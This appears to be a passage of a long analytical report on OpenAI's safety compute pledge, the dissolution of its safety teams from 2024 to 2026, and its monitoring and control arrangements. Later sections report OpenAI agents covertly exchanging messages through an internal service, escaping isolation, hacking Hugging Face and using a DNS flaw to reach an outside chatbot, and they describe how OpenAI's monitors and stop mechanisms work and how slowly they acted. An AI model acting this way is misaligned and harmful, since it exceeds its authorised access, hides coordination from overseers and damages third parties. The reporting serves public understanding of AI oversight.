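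The senators misdescribed the pledge. They left out "secured to date", and they asked about AI safety research in general, although OpenAI had promised the compute for superintelligence alignment. The broader question was easier for OpenAI to answer with a yes.

OpenAI replied to the senators on 31 July. NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024) reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told them OpenAI would keep its promise. His letter added that the commitment had always covered safety work throughout the company, not one team. Altman posted on X the next day that OpenAI would devote at least a fifth of "the computing resources" to "safety efforts across the entire company", and presented this as what OpenAI had said the previous July.

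| Who described the pledge | 20 percent of what | For what | Over what period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, July 2023 | Compute secured to date | Aligning superintelligence | Four years |
| The senators, July 2024 | OpenAI's computing resources | Research on AI safety | Not stated |
| Kwon's letter, July 2024 | Computing resources OpenAI had secured | AI safety across the company | Multiple years |
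| Altman's post, August 2024 | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company | Not stated |

Kwon was right that OpenAI had never reserved the compute for one team, since the announcement invited many teams to contribute. But the invitation was to work on a single problem, and OpenAI had listed the safety of current models separately. In a proposed reader's note under Altman's post, a user of X similarly objected that the pledge had been specifically for the superalignment effort (Birdwatch Archive, *Birdwatch Note Rating*, 2024).

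The pledge is much easier to meet if it covers all safety work rather than only work on superintelligence. Suppose that in the first year, work on superintelligence gets 1 percent of S, while other safety work, such as testing ChatGPT and training it to refuse dangerous requests, already uses 6 percent. On the schedule of 5 percent a year, OpenAI is 4 points short if only superintelligence work counts. If all safety work counts, the total is 7 percent and OpenAI is ahead of schedule without reallocating any compute.

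It also makes the pledge harder to check, partly because safety work has no clear boundary. For example, training a chatbot on human feedback makes it both safer and more useful. If that training uses another 10 percent of S, the safety total could be 7, 12 or 17 percent, depending on whether OpenAI counts none, half or all of it. One could argue for any of these choices.

Fewer people can check a company-wide total than could check the Superalignment team's share. The team had about 25 members when it closed, and they knew whether their experiments were getting chips. Checking the total would take every team's compute records and a rule for deciding which jobs count as safety work, so probably only a few managers and no outsiders could do it. The senators had asked OpenAI to describe the steps it was taking. Neither Altman's post nor the press account of Kwon's letter gives the amount of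 compute safety work had received.

The wider version of the pledge has some merit. OpenAI had closed the team by then and moved its remaining members elsewhere in the company, so a pledge to that team alone would have lapsed, and compute for safety work in other groups is better than none. But much of that work is product safety, which even an opportunistic firm would fund, so keeping the wider pledge in full would reveal less about a company's priorities than keeping the narrower one.

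### The 2026 trial

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which reached trial in spring 2026, seemed likely to produce better figures. Musk, who provided most of OpenAI's early funding, claimed the company had violated its charitable mission. Former employees testified under oath.

The trial doesn't seem to have produced a figure for safety compute. ABC News reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers early on that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", which gave them little reason to examine chip budgets. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on the AGI Readiness team, testified about the end of OpenAI's safety teams. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), a lawyer then asked her in cross-examination whether she understood that AI development required massive amounts of compute, like the compute OpenAI obtained through its deals with Microsoft. The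 question didn't address how much compute OpenAI had given to safety.

KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and that the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. Those claims did not depend on the compute pledge, so the verdict is not evidence of whether OpenAI kept the pledge.

### Monitoring and the other 20 percent

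In August 2026 OpenAI published another figure of about 20 percent for safety compute, but it measures something different from the earlier pledge.

A month earlier, OpenAI models in a test of their hacking skills had escaped their sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI also could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring system the company expanded in response.

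Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the model's actions and reasoning for signs of theft, sabotage or unauthorised access. The most serious alerts page OpenAI's staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

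OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", and said the amount varied considerably between workloads. Inference means running a model to produce output. It also happens during reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts many tasks and OpenAI then adjusts it according to the results. The monitoring covers reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as one called Sol, and all use of Astra with tools.

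The 20 percent is therefore extra compute, measured against only the work being monitored. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute and the system monitors 30 of them. Monitoring adds 6 units, which is less than 6 percent of the new total of 106. Even if the system monitored all 100, monitoring would take 20 units out of 120, or a sixth. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes the overhead correctly in one sentence and in the next calls it a fifth of an advanced computing cluster. Newspapers similarly changed the meaning of the 2023 pledge when they dropped "secured to date".

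A running cost like this rises and falls with the amount of inference being monitored. If OpenAI doubled that amount, the monitoring bill would roughly double without anyone deciding to spend more on safety, and if OpenAI paused those workloads, the bill would fall to zero. In contrast, someone has to set a research budget in advance, and it can fund experiments unrelated to the models the company is currently running.

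A drop in monitoring overhead can also be an improvement, for example if an engineer finds a way to catch the same behaviour with 5 percent overhead instead of 20. A research team whose compute fell by the same amount would just run fewer or smaller experiments. The 20 percent overhead is therefore a poor measure of how much OpenAI values safety, although it is a reasonable measure of how much compute its current safeguards use.

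The overhead may still be some evidence of commitment. OpenAI said the wider security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for the monitoring. But a company whose models have just broken into another company's systems has strong commercial and legal reasons to watch them more closely, whatever it thinks about superintelligence. OpenAI also said it was investing "aggressively" in alignment research, but did not say how much compute that research would get.

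OpenAI could still count the monitoring overhead towards its pledge. The new monitoring started in the fourth year of the 2023 pledge, when OpenAI would be using 8S in the doubling example. If it monitored an eighth of that compute, the overhead would be 0.2S, all that the narrowest reading of the pledge requires over four years. OpenAI did not mention the pledge in its August post and has not suggested counting monitoring towards it. But monitoring surely belongs among "safety efforts across the entire company", so under Altman's wording OpenAI could meet the pledge this way without running any experiments on aligning superintelligence.

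## The end of the Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams in 2024

OpenAI closed the Superalignment team in May 2024, about one year into its planned four, and the AGI Readiness team in October. The teams had different purposes and ended in different ways. Superalignment was a research programme with a public goal and a promise of compute, while AGI Readiness advised executives. Journalists nonetheless reported the second closure as a repeat of the first, as in NBC DFW's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness' resigns*.

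### What Superalignment set out to do

Three weeks after the launch, Leike put the team's four-year deadline at mid-2027 in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). OpenAI admitted in its announcement that it was "not guaranteed to succeed".

The team planned to first look for a way to train models on tasks that people can't judge, using AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems. It would then check the trained model by automating the search for bad behaviour and for warning signs in the model's internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods could detect them.

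Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, made superalignment his core research focus, and Leike was already head of alignment. Some of the team's staff came from OpenAI's previous alignment team, so part of the investment announced in July 2023 was already in place. The closure also affected people who had worked on alignment at OpenAI before the compute pledge.

### What it produced

The Superalignment team published its first paper in December 2023. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked whether a weak supervisor can get good work out of a much stronger model. Nobody can yet test this with people supervising a superhuman model, so they had a small model supervise a large one instead.

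They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained the large model on those flawed labels. To find out how well the large model could have done, they also trained a version of it on the correct answers. Their main measure is the share of the performance gap that the large model recovers:

(large model taught by the small one − small model) / (large model taught correctly − small model)

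Suppose the small model gets 60 percent of answers right and the large one could get 90 percent. If the large model reaches 75 percent after learning from the small model's labels, it has recovered half the gap. If it had only learned to copy the small model's mistakes, it would have scored 60 percent and recovered none of the gap.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when taught by a model of roughly GPT-2's ability. Burns and colleagues had expected some success because a large model may already be able to do such tasks from its earlier training, in which case the labels only need to draw out that ability. When they changed the training to encourage the large model to be confident in its own answers, even when these contradicted the teacher's, the share rose to nearly 80 percent.

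The results were much worse on the data OpenAI uses to teach ChatGPT which answers people prefer, and no method worked consistently across language tasks, chess puzzles and preference data. The poor results on preference data matter because the standard technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, depends on such data. Burns and colleagues concluded that this technique will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work, which the team was formed to do.

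OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) also explained how the analogy could mislead. A future model may be very good at imitating people, and could copy a human supervisor's errors more readily than GPT-4 copied a small model's. The large models had also learned from text by humans, who can already do these tasks, but no such text exists for superhuman abilities. The paper called the method a proof of concept, and OpenAI released code so that others could build on it.

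In the same post, OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for outside researchers, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. According to OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, academic labs, nonprofits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half as a stipend and half for compute and research costs. Applicants did not need experience in alignment.

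OpenAI's grants continued after the team closed. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024) announced one in November, six months after the closure, and reported an acceptance rate below 2 percent. OpenAI cannot easily recover money that a university has already received.

The paper and the grants show that the Superalignment team did real work, but not that OpenAI funded it at the promised level, which members of the team disputed.

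### The board crisis of November 2023

The team had lost Sutskever, its most influential member, because he voted to fire Altman a month before the paper came out. The board also removed Brockman as chairman, and he quit in protest. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Dissolves High-Profile Safety Team After Chief Scientist Sutskever’s Exit* (2024) describes five days in which investors revolted and nearly all of the roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman returned. Sutskever signed it too and said he regretted his part in the firing. OpenAI soon reinstated Altman.

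Goldman and Kahn (2024) write in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that safety was a point of contention among board members and others at the company. This does not establish that the board fired Altman over safety. The consequences for Superalignment are clearer, because Sutskever stayed away from the office, although he remained chief scientist until May 2024.

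OpenAI had also dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, before the team's leaders left. Both had worked on the December paper. One of Bloomberg's sources said Izmailov had already moved off the team.

### The resignations of May 2024

Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024. Leike followed within hours with a post that read "I resigned" (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*).

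When Sutskever left, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial" under its current leadership, including Altman. Leike wrote in a long thread on the Friday that he had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world for this research, but had disagreed with its leaders about the company's "core priorities" for quite some time. He wanted the company to focus much more on security, monitoring, preparedness, safety and AI's effects on society. Journalists most often quoted his statement that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

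The shortage of compute was only one of several problems Leike mentioned. A person familiar with the situation told Bloomberg that Sutskever's exit was the last straw for Leike, which fits his own account of a long disagreement. Leike's openness was unusual because OpenAI's exit agreements discouraged departing employees from criticising the company.

OpenAI released GPT-4o in the same week as the resignations. Meyer (2024) later reported in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that staff had only nine days to test the model's safety before launch, according to people familiar with the situation. If they are right, product deadlines were squeezing safety work, as Leike claimed. But the story concerns tests of a current product, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI treated research on superintelligence.

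### OpenAI's account and its critics

The public learned of the closure through reporters on Friday 17 May, the day of Leike's thread, although OpenAI had announced the team's creation on its own website. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it would no longer keep Superalignment as a separate unit and was "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts" to help the company meet its safety goals. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* credits Wired and other outlets with first confirming the news.

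Silicon UK's *Former OpenAI Executive Raises Safety Concerns* quotes Altman's reply to Leike, posted the same day: "he's right we have a lot more to do". On Saturday he and Brockman published their longer statement, which favoured testing models under development over theoretical work. They wrote that making a new technology safe for the first time "isn't easy", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024).

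One reasonable argument for integration is that alignment researchers who sit with the people building a model may influence it more than a separate group whose papers the builders can ignore. Burns and colleagues worked with existing models because that let them measure progress. But a researcher who joins a product or model team gets a manager with other targets, nobody is left to argue for a separate alignment budget, and outsiders can no longer see the work.

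Some observers thought the team itself was the problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI wipes out its super AI safety team* quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI researcher, who thought AGI was far off. He wrote that groups who believe in an impending "Great Evil" grow more extreme until they become toxic to the organisation that funds them, and eventually leave. In his account, OpenAI's managers had stopped believing that AGI was close and cut resources accordingly. The Decoder pointed out that this is hard to reconcile with the views of John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who took over Leike's role, because he also thought AGI could come soon. LeCun gave no evidence about what had happened inside the team, so his account is a conjecture.

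### A successor who left within three months

Schulman, whose research centred on large language models, became scientific lead for OpenAI's alignment work. Jakub Pachocki, the research director, replaced Sutskever as chief scientist. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI sets up safety committee as it starts training new model* (2024) reported that some members of the team moved to other groups. On paper, the research therefore had a leader and at least some of its staff.

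Schulman left OpenAI in August 2024, less than three months after taking over its alignment work. He went to Anthropic, a rival developer that Leike had also joined. Sutskever founded his own company.

Later that month Fortune (2024) listed other safety researchers who had left, including Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu, all of whom had worked on the weak-to-strong paper. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the magazine that resignations had decimated the group working on AGI safety. Meyer puts the loss at around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff. The weak-to-strong paper lists 12 authors, at least seven of whom had left by the end of August: Burns, Izmailov, Kirchner, Aschenbrenner, Wu, Leike and Sutskever.

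These departures undermine OpenAI's account more than the closure does, because OpenAI could only integrate researchers who stayed. But OpenAI did not initiate most of the departures. After Leike moved to Anthropic, researchers who wanted to keep working with him had a good reason to follow, regardless of how OpenAI allocated its computing power.

### The Safety and Security Committee

On 28 May, eleven days after the closure became public, OpenAI (2024) announced that its board had formed a Safety and Security Committee and that the company had recently begun training its next frontier model. Directors Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman led the committee. Five senior employees joined them, including Schulman, Pachocki and Aleksander Madry, the head of Preparedness. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's processes and safeguards and make recommendations to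 the full board. OpenAI would then publish an update on the recommendations it adopted.

This first version of the committee had little independence. Altman was helping to review processes he was responsible for as chief executive, and the committee could only recommend changes to a board on which he also sat. Fortune (2024) suggested that his role could attract scrutiny, given Leike's criticisms.

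OpenAI changed both features in September. Fortune (2024) reported that Zico Kolter, head of Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, would chair an independent committee with D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general. The committee could supervise safety evaluations and delay a launch until OpenAI had dealt with any safety concerns.

The committee's directors could postpone a release, a power that Superalignment never had. But the committee did not replace the team, because someone still had to work out how to align a system smarter than its supervisors. A committee also uses far fewer resources than a research programme, since it needs only the time of a few people and almost no compute.

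Of the five employees OpenAI named in May, three had left or changed jobs by November. In July, OpenAI moved Madry to a job focused on AI reasoning, though it told CNBC he would still do core safety work. Schulman left in August, and Lilian Weng, the head of Safety Systems, left in November, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*.

### Brundage and AGI Readiness

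Miles Brundage led AGI Readiness and advised OpenAI's executives and board. He had been at OpenAI for more than six years, first as a policy researcher. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he credits the teams he led with starting OpenAI's programme of external red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave before release. Those teams also drove the first several system cards, documents that describe a model's risks and how the company tested for them. The economists who studied AI's effects on work had been part of AGI Readiness until shortly before he left.

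He announced his resignation on Wednesday 23 October 2024 and left that Friday. He gave three reasons and said he could not easily rank them.

- The opportunity costs had become very high. He lacked time for research he thought important, and OpenAI was so prominent that it was hard to publish on every topic he cared about. He thought some limits on publishing were reasonable in industry, and had helped to write OpenAI's, but for him they had "become too much".
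- He wanted to be less biased, and for other people to see him that way. He thought the public was right to question policy ideas from people with a financial stake in AI.
- He had done much of what he set out to do. He had already told executives and the board what he thought OpenAI needed to do, and believed he could do more about the world's readiness from outside.

In the post's most quoted line, Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world was not ready either. He added that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial, though it sounds like an accusation out of context. He also distinguished being ready now from being on track to be ready in time. He described recent additions to the board as steps in the right direction and told readers that, in many or most cases, they should work at OpenAI if they could.

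He criticized the industry, writing that companies cut corners on safety partly because they cannot verify what rivals are doing and suspect that those rivals will later change their minds. Developers therefore face the problem of reversible investment when they judge one another's commitments.

Brundage did not say who decided to disband his team. Its economists moved under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist, and the other members went to various teams. Brundage was working with Joshua Achiam to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment, a team Achiam was building. He did not name a successor as adviser to the executives and the board.

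OpenAI said it fully supported Brundage's decision to leave and expected his work to have a wider impact outside the company. It also offered his new venture funding, credits for using its models and early access to new ones, and would have no right to review what he published. He had not yet accepted, because the support might compromise his independence or appear to.

Critics looked for a grievance behind the friendly language. Meyer observes that OpenAI had narrowed Brundage's job over the years while hiring more senior policy staff, and suggests that losing the economists to Chatterji may have finally prompted him to leave. In the Obsolete Newsletter, the journalist Garrison Lovely notes that Brundage left while OpenAI was reportedly planning to become a for-profit company, and that he had written in 2019 that its nonprofit status was part of what attracted him. Lovely also suggests that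 Brundage may have softened his criticism so as not to deter safety-minded people from joining.

Each of these is possible, but there is no direct evidence for any of them. Lovely himself allows that Brundage may have had few complaints. Brundage was also among the first to sign the 2023 letter calling for Altman's return, which makes a long-standing quarrel with Altman less likely. He openly included a complaint about OpenAI in the first reason he gave.

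His departure was still a loss to the company that no reassignment could make up for. In a farewell message that Lovely published, Brundage mentioned colleagues who were sad to lose someone willing to raise concerns. He told them that speaking up is easier than people think and that they had an obligation to do it.

### One word for two events

| | Superalignment | AGI Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Main job | Research on controlling AI much smarter than humans | Advice to executives and the board |
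| How the closure became public | Press reports on the day of Leike's thread | Brundage's resignation post |
| Who announced it | OpenAI, in a statement to Bloomberg | Brundage |
| Did the leader protest? | Leike did, Sutskever did not | No, though he criticised the industry |
| Named successor | Schulman, who left within three months | Chatterji for economics, Achiam for some projects, nobody for the advice |
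| Promised resources | A fifth of the compute secured by July 2023, over four years | None made public |

OpenAI dissolved both teams, and neither continued as a unit with its own leader and remit. Each team's leader left before the dissolution or at about the same time, and OpenAI moved the remaining members elsewhere rather than laying off the whole team.

Only Superalignment had a public goal, a deadline and a promise of compute. People had relied on that promise when they took jobs at OpenAI, and the team's closure gave them a reason to ask whether the company still meant to keep it. AGI Readiness had made no comparable promise to outsiders. It mainly advised OpenAI's leadership, which already knew what the team did and how much it listened to the team's advice.

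People inside the company therefore probably lost the most from the second closure. If the board stopped getting regular advice on the company's readiness, it lost a possible source of bad news, even if every economist and policy researcher kept a job. Brundage's post doesn't rule out that someone else took over the advice later, and the more powerful board committee could have asked for it.

Leike's protest also makes the two closures look more different than they may have been. If he had left as quietly as Sutskever, the public would have had only OpenAI's description of the end of Superalignment as "integration", and might have seen it as another reorganisation. Brundage's projects had a gentler start in their new team, Mission Alignment, but The Next Web reports that OpenAI disbanded that team too in February 2026, after 16 months.

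## Mission Alignment and Preparedness in 2026

Nobody disputes that OpenAI closed Superalignment and AGI Readiness, but the two cases from 2026 are harder to classify. OpenAI closed Mission Alignment, though little of that team's work was safety work in the ordinary sense. The company denies closing Preparedness, which clearly did safety work.

### Mission Alignment

Altman announced the Mission Alignment team on 25 September 2024, the same day that Murati and two key researchers said they were leaving. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and that Achiam, its leader, would become "chief futurist". The columnist discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, a rival, but the report consists mostly of factual claims that OpenAI could easily have corrected.

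OpenAI said the team explained its mission, while Platformer says the team promoted it. Despite the team's name, neither description mentions alignment research.

OpenAI dissolved its Mission Alignment team, but that reveals little about its safety spending. Even an opportunistic firm would pay seven people to explain its mission, so neither hiring nor reassigning them tells observers much. In August 2026, The Next Web left Mission Alignment out of its list of safety structures that OpenAI had taken apart.

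Some safety-related work probably suffered. The projects that Brundage had handed to Achiam needed to be reassigned for the second time in 16 months. Achiam did not stay long in his new post, and ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the Financial Times was listing him among OpenAI's recent departures.

### Preparedness and its framework

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in October 2023, shortly before the UK's AI Safety Summit. In its written update for the summit, OpenAI said the team would drive its work on catastrophic risks. It published the Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling those risks, that December.

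Under the current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, the company may not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold for a dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, recommends safeguards. Top management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions.

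The staff who tested the models could therefore influence a launch through their findings, but others made the decision. The framework can also remain in place after the team is gone. When OpenAI announced a separate document on its legal obligations, it called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The dispute described below is about the team, not the framework.

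### A team that often changed leaders

OpenAI moved its first head of Preparedness, Madry, to other work in July 2024 without a public announcement. A former senior employee told Obsolete, Lovely's newsletter, that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all".

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela succeeded him, and Tejal Patwardhan managed the team's daily operations. Candela stepped down about eight months later to become what he called an intern on a team that applies AI to healthcare. Outsiders learned of it three weeks later from his LinkedIn page.

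In April 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had put all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal. Several teams, including those for evaluations and safety mitigations, now shared the preparedness work. More than a year later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split the work among existing teams.

The next head named in press accounts is Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI hired from Anthropic in February 2026. By then OpenAI may have rebuilt a central team, or Scandinaro may have been coordinating people already working in different teams. If he was mainly a coordinator, OpenAI had less to break up that summer than the headlines suggested.

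### Safety moves under research

In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, previously a vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems since Weng left in 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became its interim head under Glaese.

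PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), citing Wired, gives Chen's reasons. He wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them sooner, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He told Wired that integration would give safety "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

The merger affected Preparedness because Heidecke's job had included its evaluations of dangerous capabilities, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Those evaluations were therefore already part of a larger safety organisation, which now answered to an executive who also ran research.

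### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and given its responsibilities to senior staff in existing teams. Dent (2026) relayed the explanation that this was part of a "streamlining" process. The company was preparing to go public, and Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT.

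"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told several outlets, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, "our head of safety". AI self-improvement here means AI systems building better AI systems.

The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) initially repeated the Financial Times story without asking OpenAI for comment. An update acknowledged that it should have asked and added OpenAI's denial, but noted that the arrangement OpenAI described matched the newspaper's report. In both accounts, senior people in existing teams handle separate risks. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Scandinaro stayed and now works on the implications of self-improving AI, a narrower subject than his old one.

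It is still disputed whether these people form a team with its own leader and remit. Parts of the remit seem to survive. It is less clear whether the team has a leader, because Scandinaro has moved and OpenAI named only Jain, who is responsible for safety as a whole. If nobody below her heads Preparedness, OpenAI has dissolved the team, even if its members still meet and use the name.

OpenAI could have settled the matter by naming a new head. Its not doing so makes the Financial Times account somewhat more likely, but two sentences from a press office are weak evidence, since OpenAI might regard Jain as the team's leader or might have been about to appoint someone.

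The dispute also affects the exit cost. In the earlier model, a token team cost its company 4 a quarter. A team that exists only in name costs nothing, and if outsiders cannot tell it from a real one, the company also avoids the penalty for closing a team. A company could withdraw cheaply this way, whether or not OpenAI did.

### The attack on Hugging Face and the pauses

The reorganisation coincided with OpenAI's most serious safety incident to that point. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, summarises the account OpenAI published on 26 August of how the models got out.

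The most active model in the hacking test was an internal research model, about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI did not plan to release. The agents (copies of a model that act on their own) could fetch software components from an internal service called Artifactory. By writing files to it and reading each other's files, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart could exchange messages. They also used it to reach the internet, and eventually broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

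The main events were, in order:

- **4–5 July:** Artifactory became unstable and stopped. OpenAI began treating the failure as a security incident the next day.
- **10 July:** Wired reported that OpenAI was merging safety into research and that Heidecke was leaving.
- **11–13 July:** The agents attacked Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July.
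- **End of July:** OpenAI disbanded Preparedness, if the Financial Times is right.
- **18 August:** OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release, and was holding back its largest planned training run. The cause was its concern about Astra's hacking ability, which also led it to expand its monitoring.
- **20 September:** An agent in training used a flaw in the DNS settings, which translate internet names into addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.
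- **28 September:** Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

The dates do not establish that OpenAI lost control of its models because it had weakened its safety staff, or that it punished the staff for the loss of control. The agents were already misusing Artifactory before the merger became public, so the merger is a poor explanation for their escape. The attack on Hugging Face could not have caused the merger, which Wired had reported the day before the attack began. OpenAI was already investigating the Artifactory failure by then, but the reasons Chen gave for the merger were about the speed of training and releases.

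The events at the end of July are more ambiguous. OpenAI might have blamed Preparedness for missing the danger. It might have planned to streamline the company anyway, or it might have wanted Scandinaro to work on self-improvement and seen no need to replace him. All three explanations would have produced the same order of events, so outsiders would need something like the memo ordering the change, or testimony from the people who decided on it, to tell them apart.

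Coincidences are also common when a company has many incidents. If alarming events happen at random, once every 30 days on average, the chance that at least one falls in the three weeks before a given reorganisation is 1 − e^(−21/30), or about 50 percent.

The August pause came after the team was reportedly gone. The Next Web counts this in OpenAI's favour because someone could still slow down a model. But the pause is weak evidence that the new arrangement works as well as the old one, because the people who assessed Astra may have been the same as before, continuing work they began while Preparedness still had a head.

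### One safety team or many specialists

The case for spreading safety specialists among the teams that build models resembles the one for integrating Superalignment. The Next Web observes that warnings sent to a central department can be ignored, and that many security organisations have moved their specialists closer to the engineers for this reason. Moving them can also save time, because a biologist who works alongside the engineers can raise a problem while it is still easy to fix, whereas a separate team that tests finished models may not find it until the week of the launch.

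The case for a separate team is strongest when its findings are unwelcome. Preparedness had to judge whether models had crossed thresholds that could delay their release, and borderline results leave room for interpretation. Suppose a model crosses a threshold by completing half of a set of hacking tasks, and it completes 48 percent on the first attempt. A tester who works for the launch manager can honestly report that the model stayed below the threshold, but one whose manager has no stake in the launch has more reason to give the model better tools and run the test again.

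Specialists in separate teams may also miss risks that span their subjects. The Hugging Face attack involved hacking skill, cooperation between agents and a failure of isolation, and a cyber lead might have caught only the hacking skill. It can also become unclear who is responsible for what. One former employee, describing OpenAI's safety procedures to Obsolete in 2025, said "I could never really tell what we had promised". Dividing the work among more teams probably did not help.

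The specialists' independence depends on whom they answer to. The Next Web says senior people in the teams that ship the product now make the decisions. OpenAI, however, says its research leaders for the three risks report to Jain, whose job is safety. If that is true in practice, they have kept some of the independence of a separate team while working closer to the models.

Under the July memo, Jain in turn reported to Glaese, who runs both research and safety. Glaese can therefore settle a conflict between a safety assessment and a research schedule herself, whereas two executives with separate responsibilities would have had to argue it before someone else. She may well decide in favour of safety, and she knows more about the models than an outsider would.

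A reporting line is of little use to employees who are afraid to object. The week after OpenAI fired them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the company's safety oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. All three had worked on safety and alignment, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a research organisation that investigated the Hugging Face incident. They say their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work openly with outside experts, and they deny being the source of a leak to The Information.

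The letter gives only their side, and it is not about how Preparedness is organised. But if their account is right, a central team would not have solved the problem, because OpenAI can dismiss a member of a separate team as easily as a specialist in a product group.

### The arrangements of November 2026

On 18 November, under pressure, OpenAI published its fullest description of how it now controls these risks. California sued the company that month over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that four outside organisations had agreed to assess its safeguards.

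OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into three stages. Before a model enters the next stage, it has to pass a safety review that covers both the model and the safeguards around it. The main protections change because the model gains access to more people and systems, as 日本時事新聞 sets out:

| Stage | Who uses the model and where | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated systems without internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
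| Internal deployment | Employees in their normal work, with access to the internet, Slack and OpenAI's source code | Alignment, filters that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers | Alignment, filters, and investigation of suspicious use afterwards |

OpenAI relies on isolation during research because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It has also built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researchers did not include an off switch in their own programs.

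The September incident gives some idea of how much this might help. The monitoring system detected the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to examine it three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. The 35 seconds run from the order to stop, so they exclude the time people need to work out what is happening and decide to give the order, which may have been most of the delay.

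The Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at each stage. Those decisions are overseen by the Safety and Security Committee, which is now part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit parent. Any employee can propose publishing an incident, and the advisory group has the final say when staff disagree. OpenAI says it will stop training or hold back a release if there isn't enough evidence of safety.

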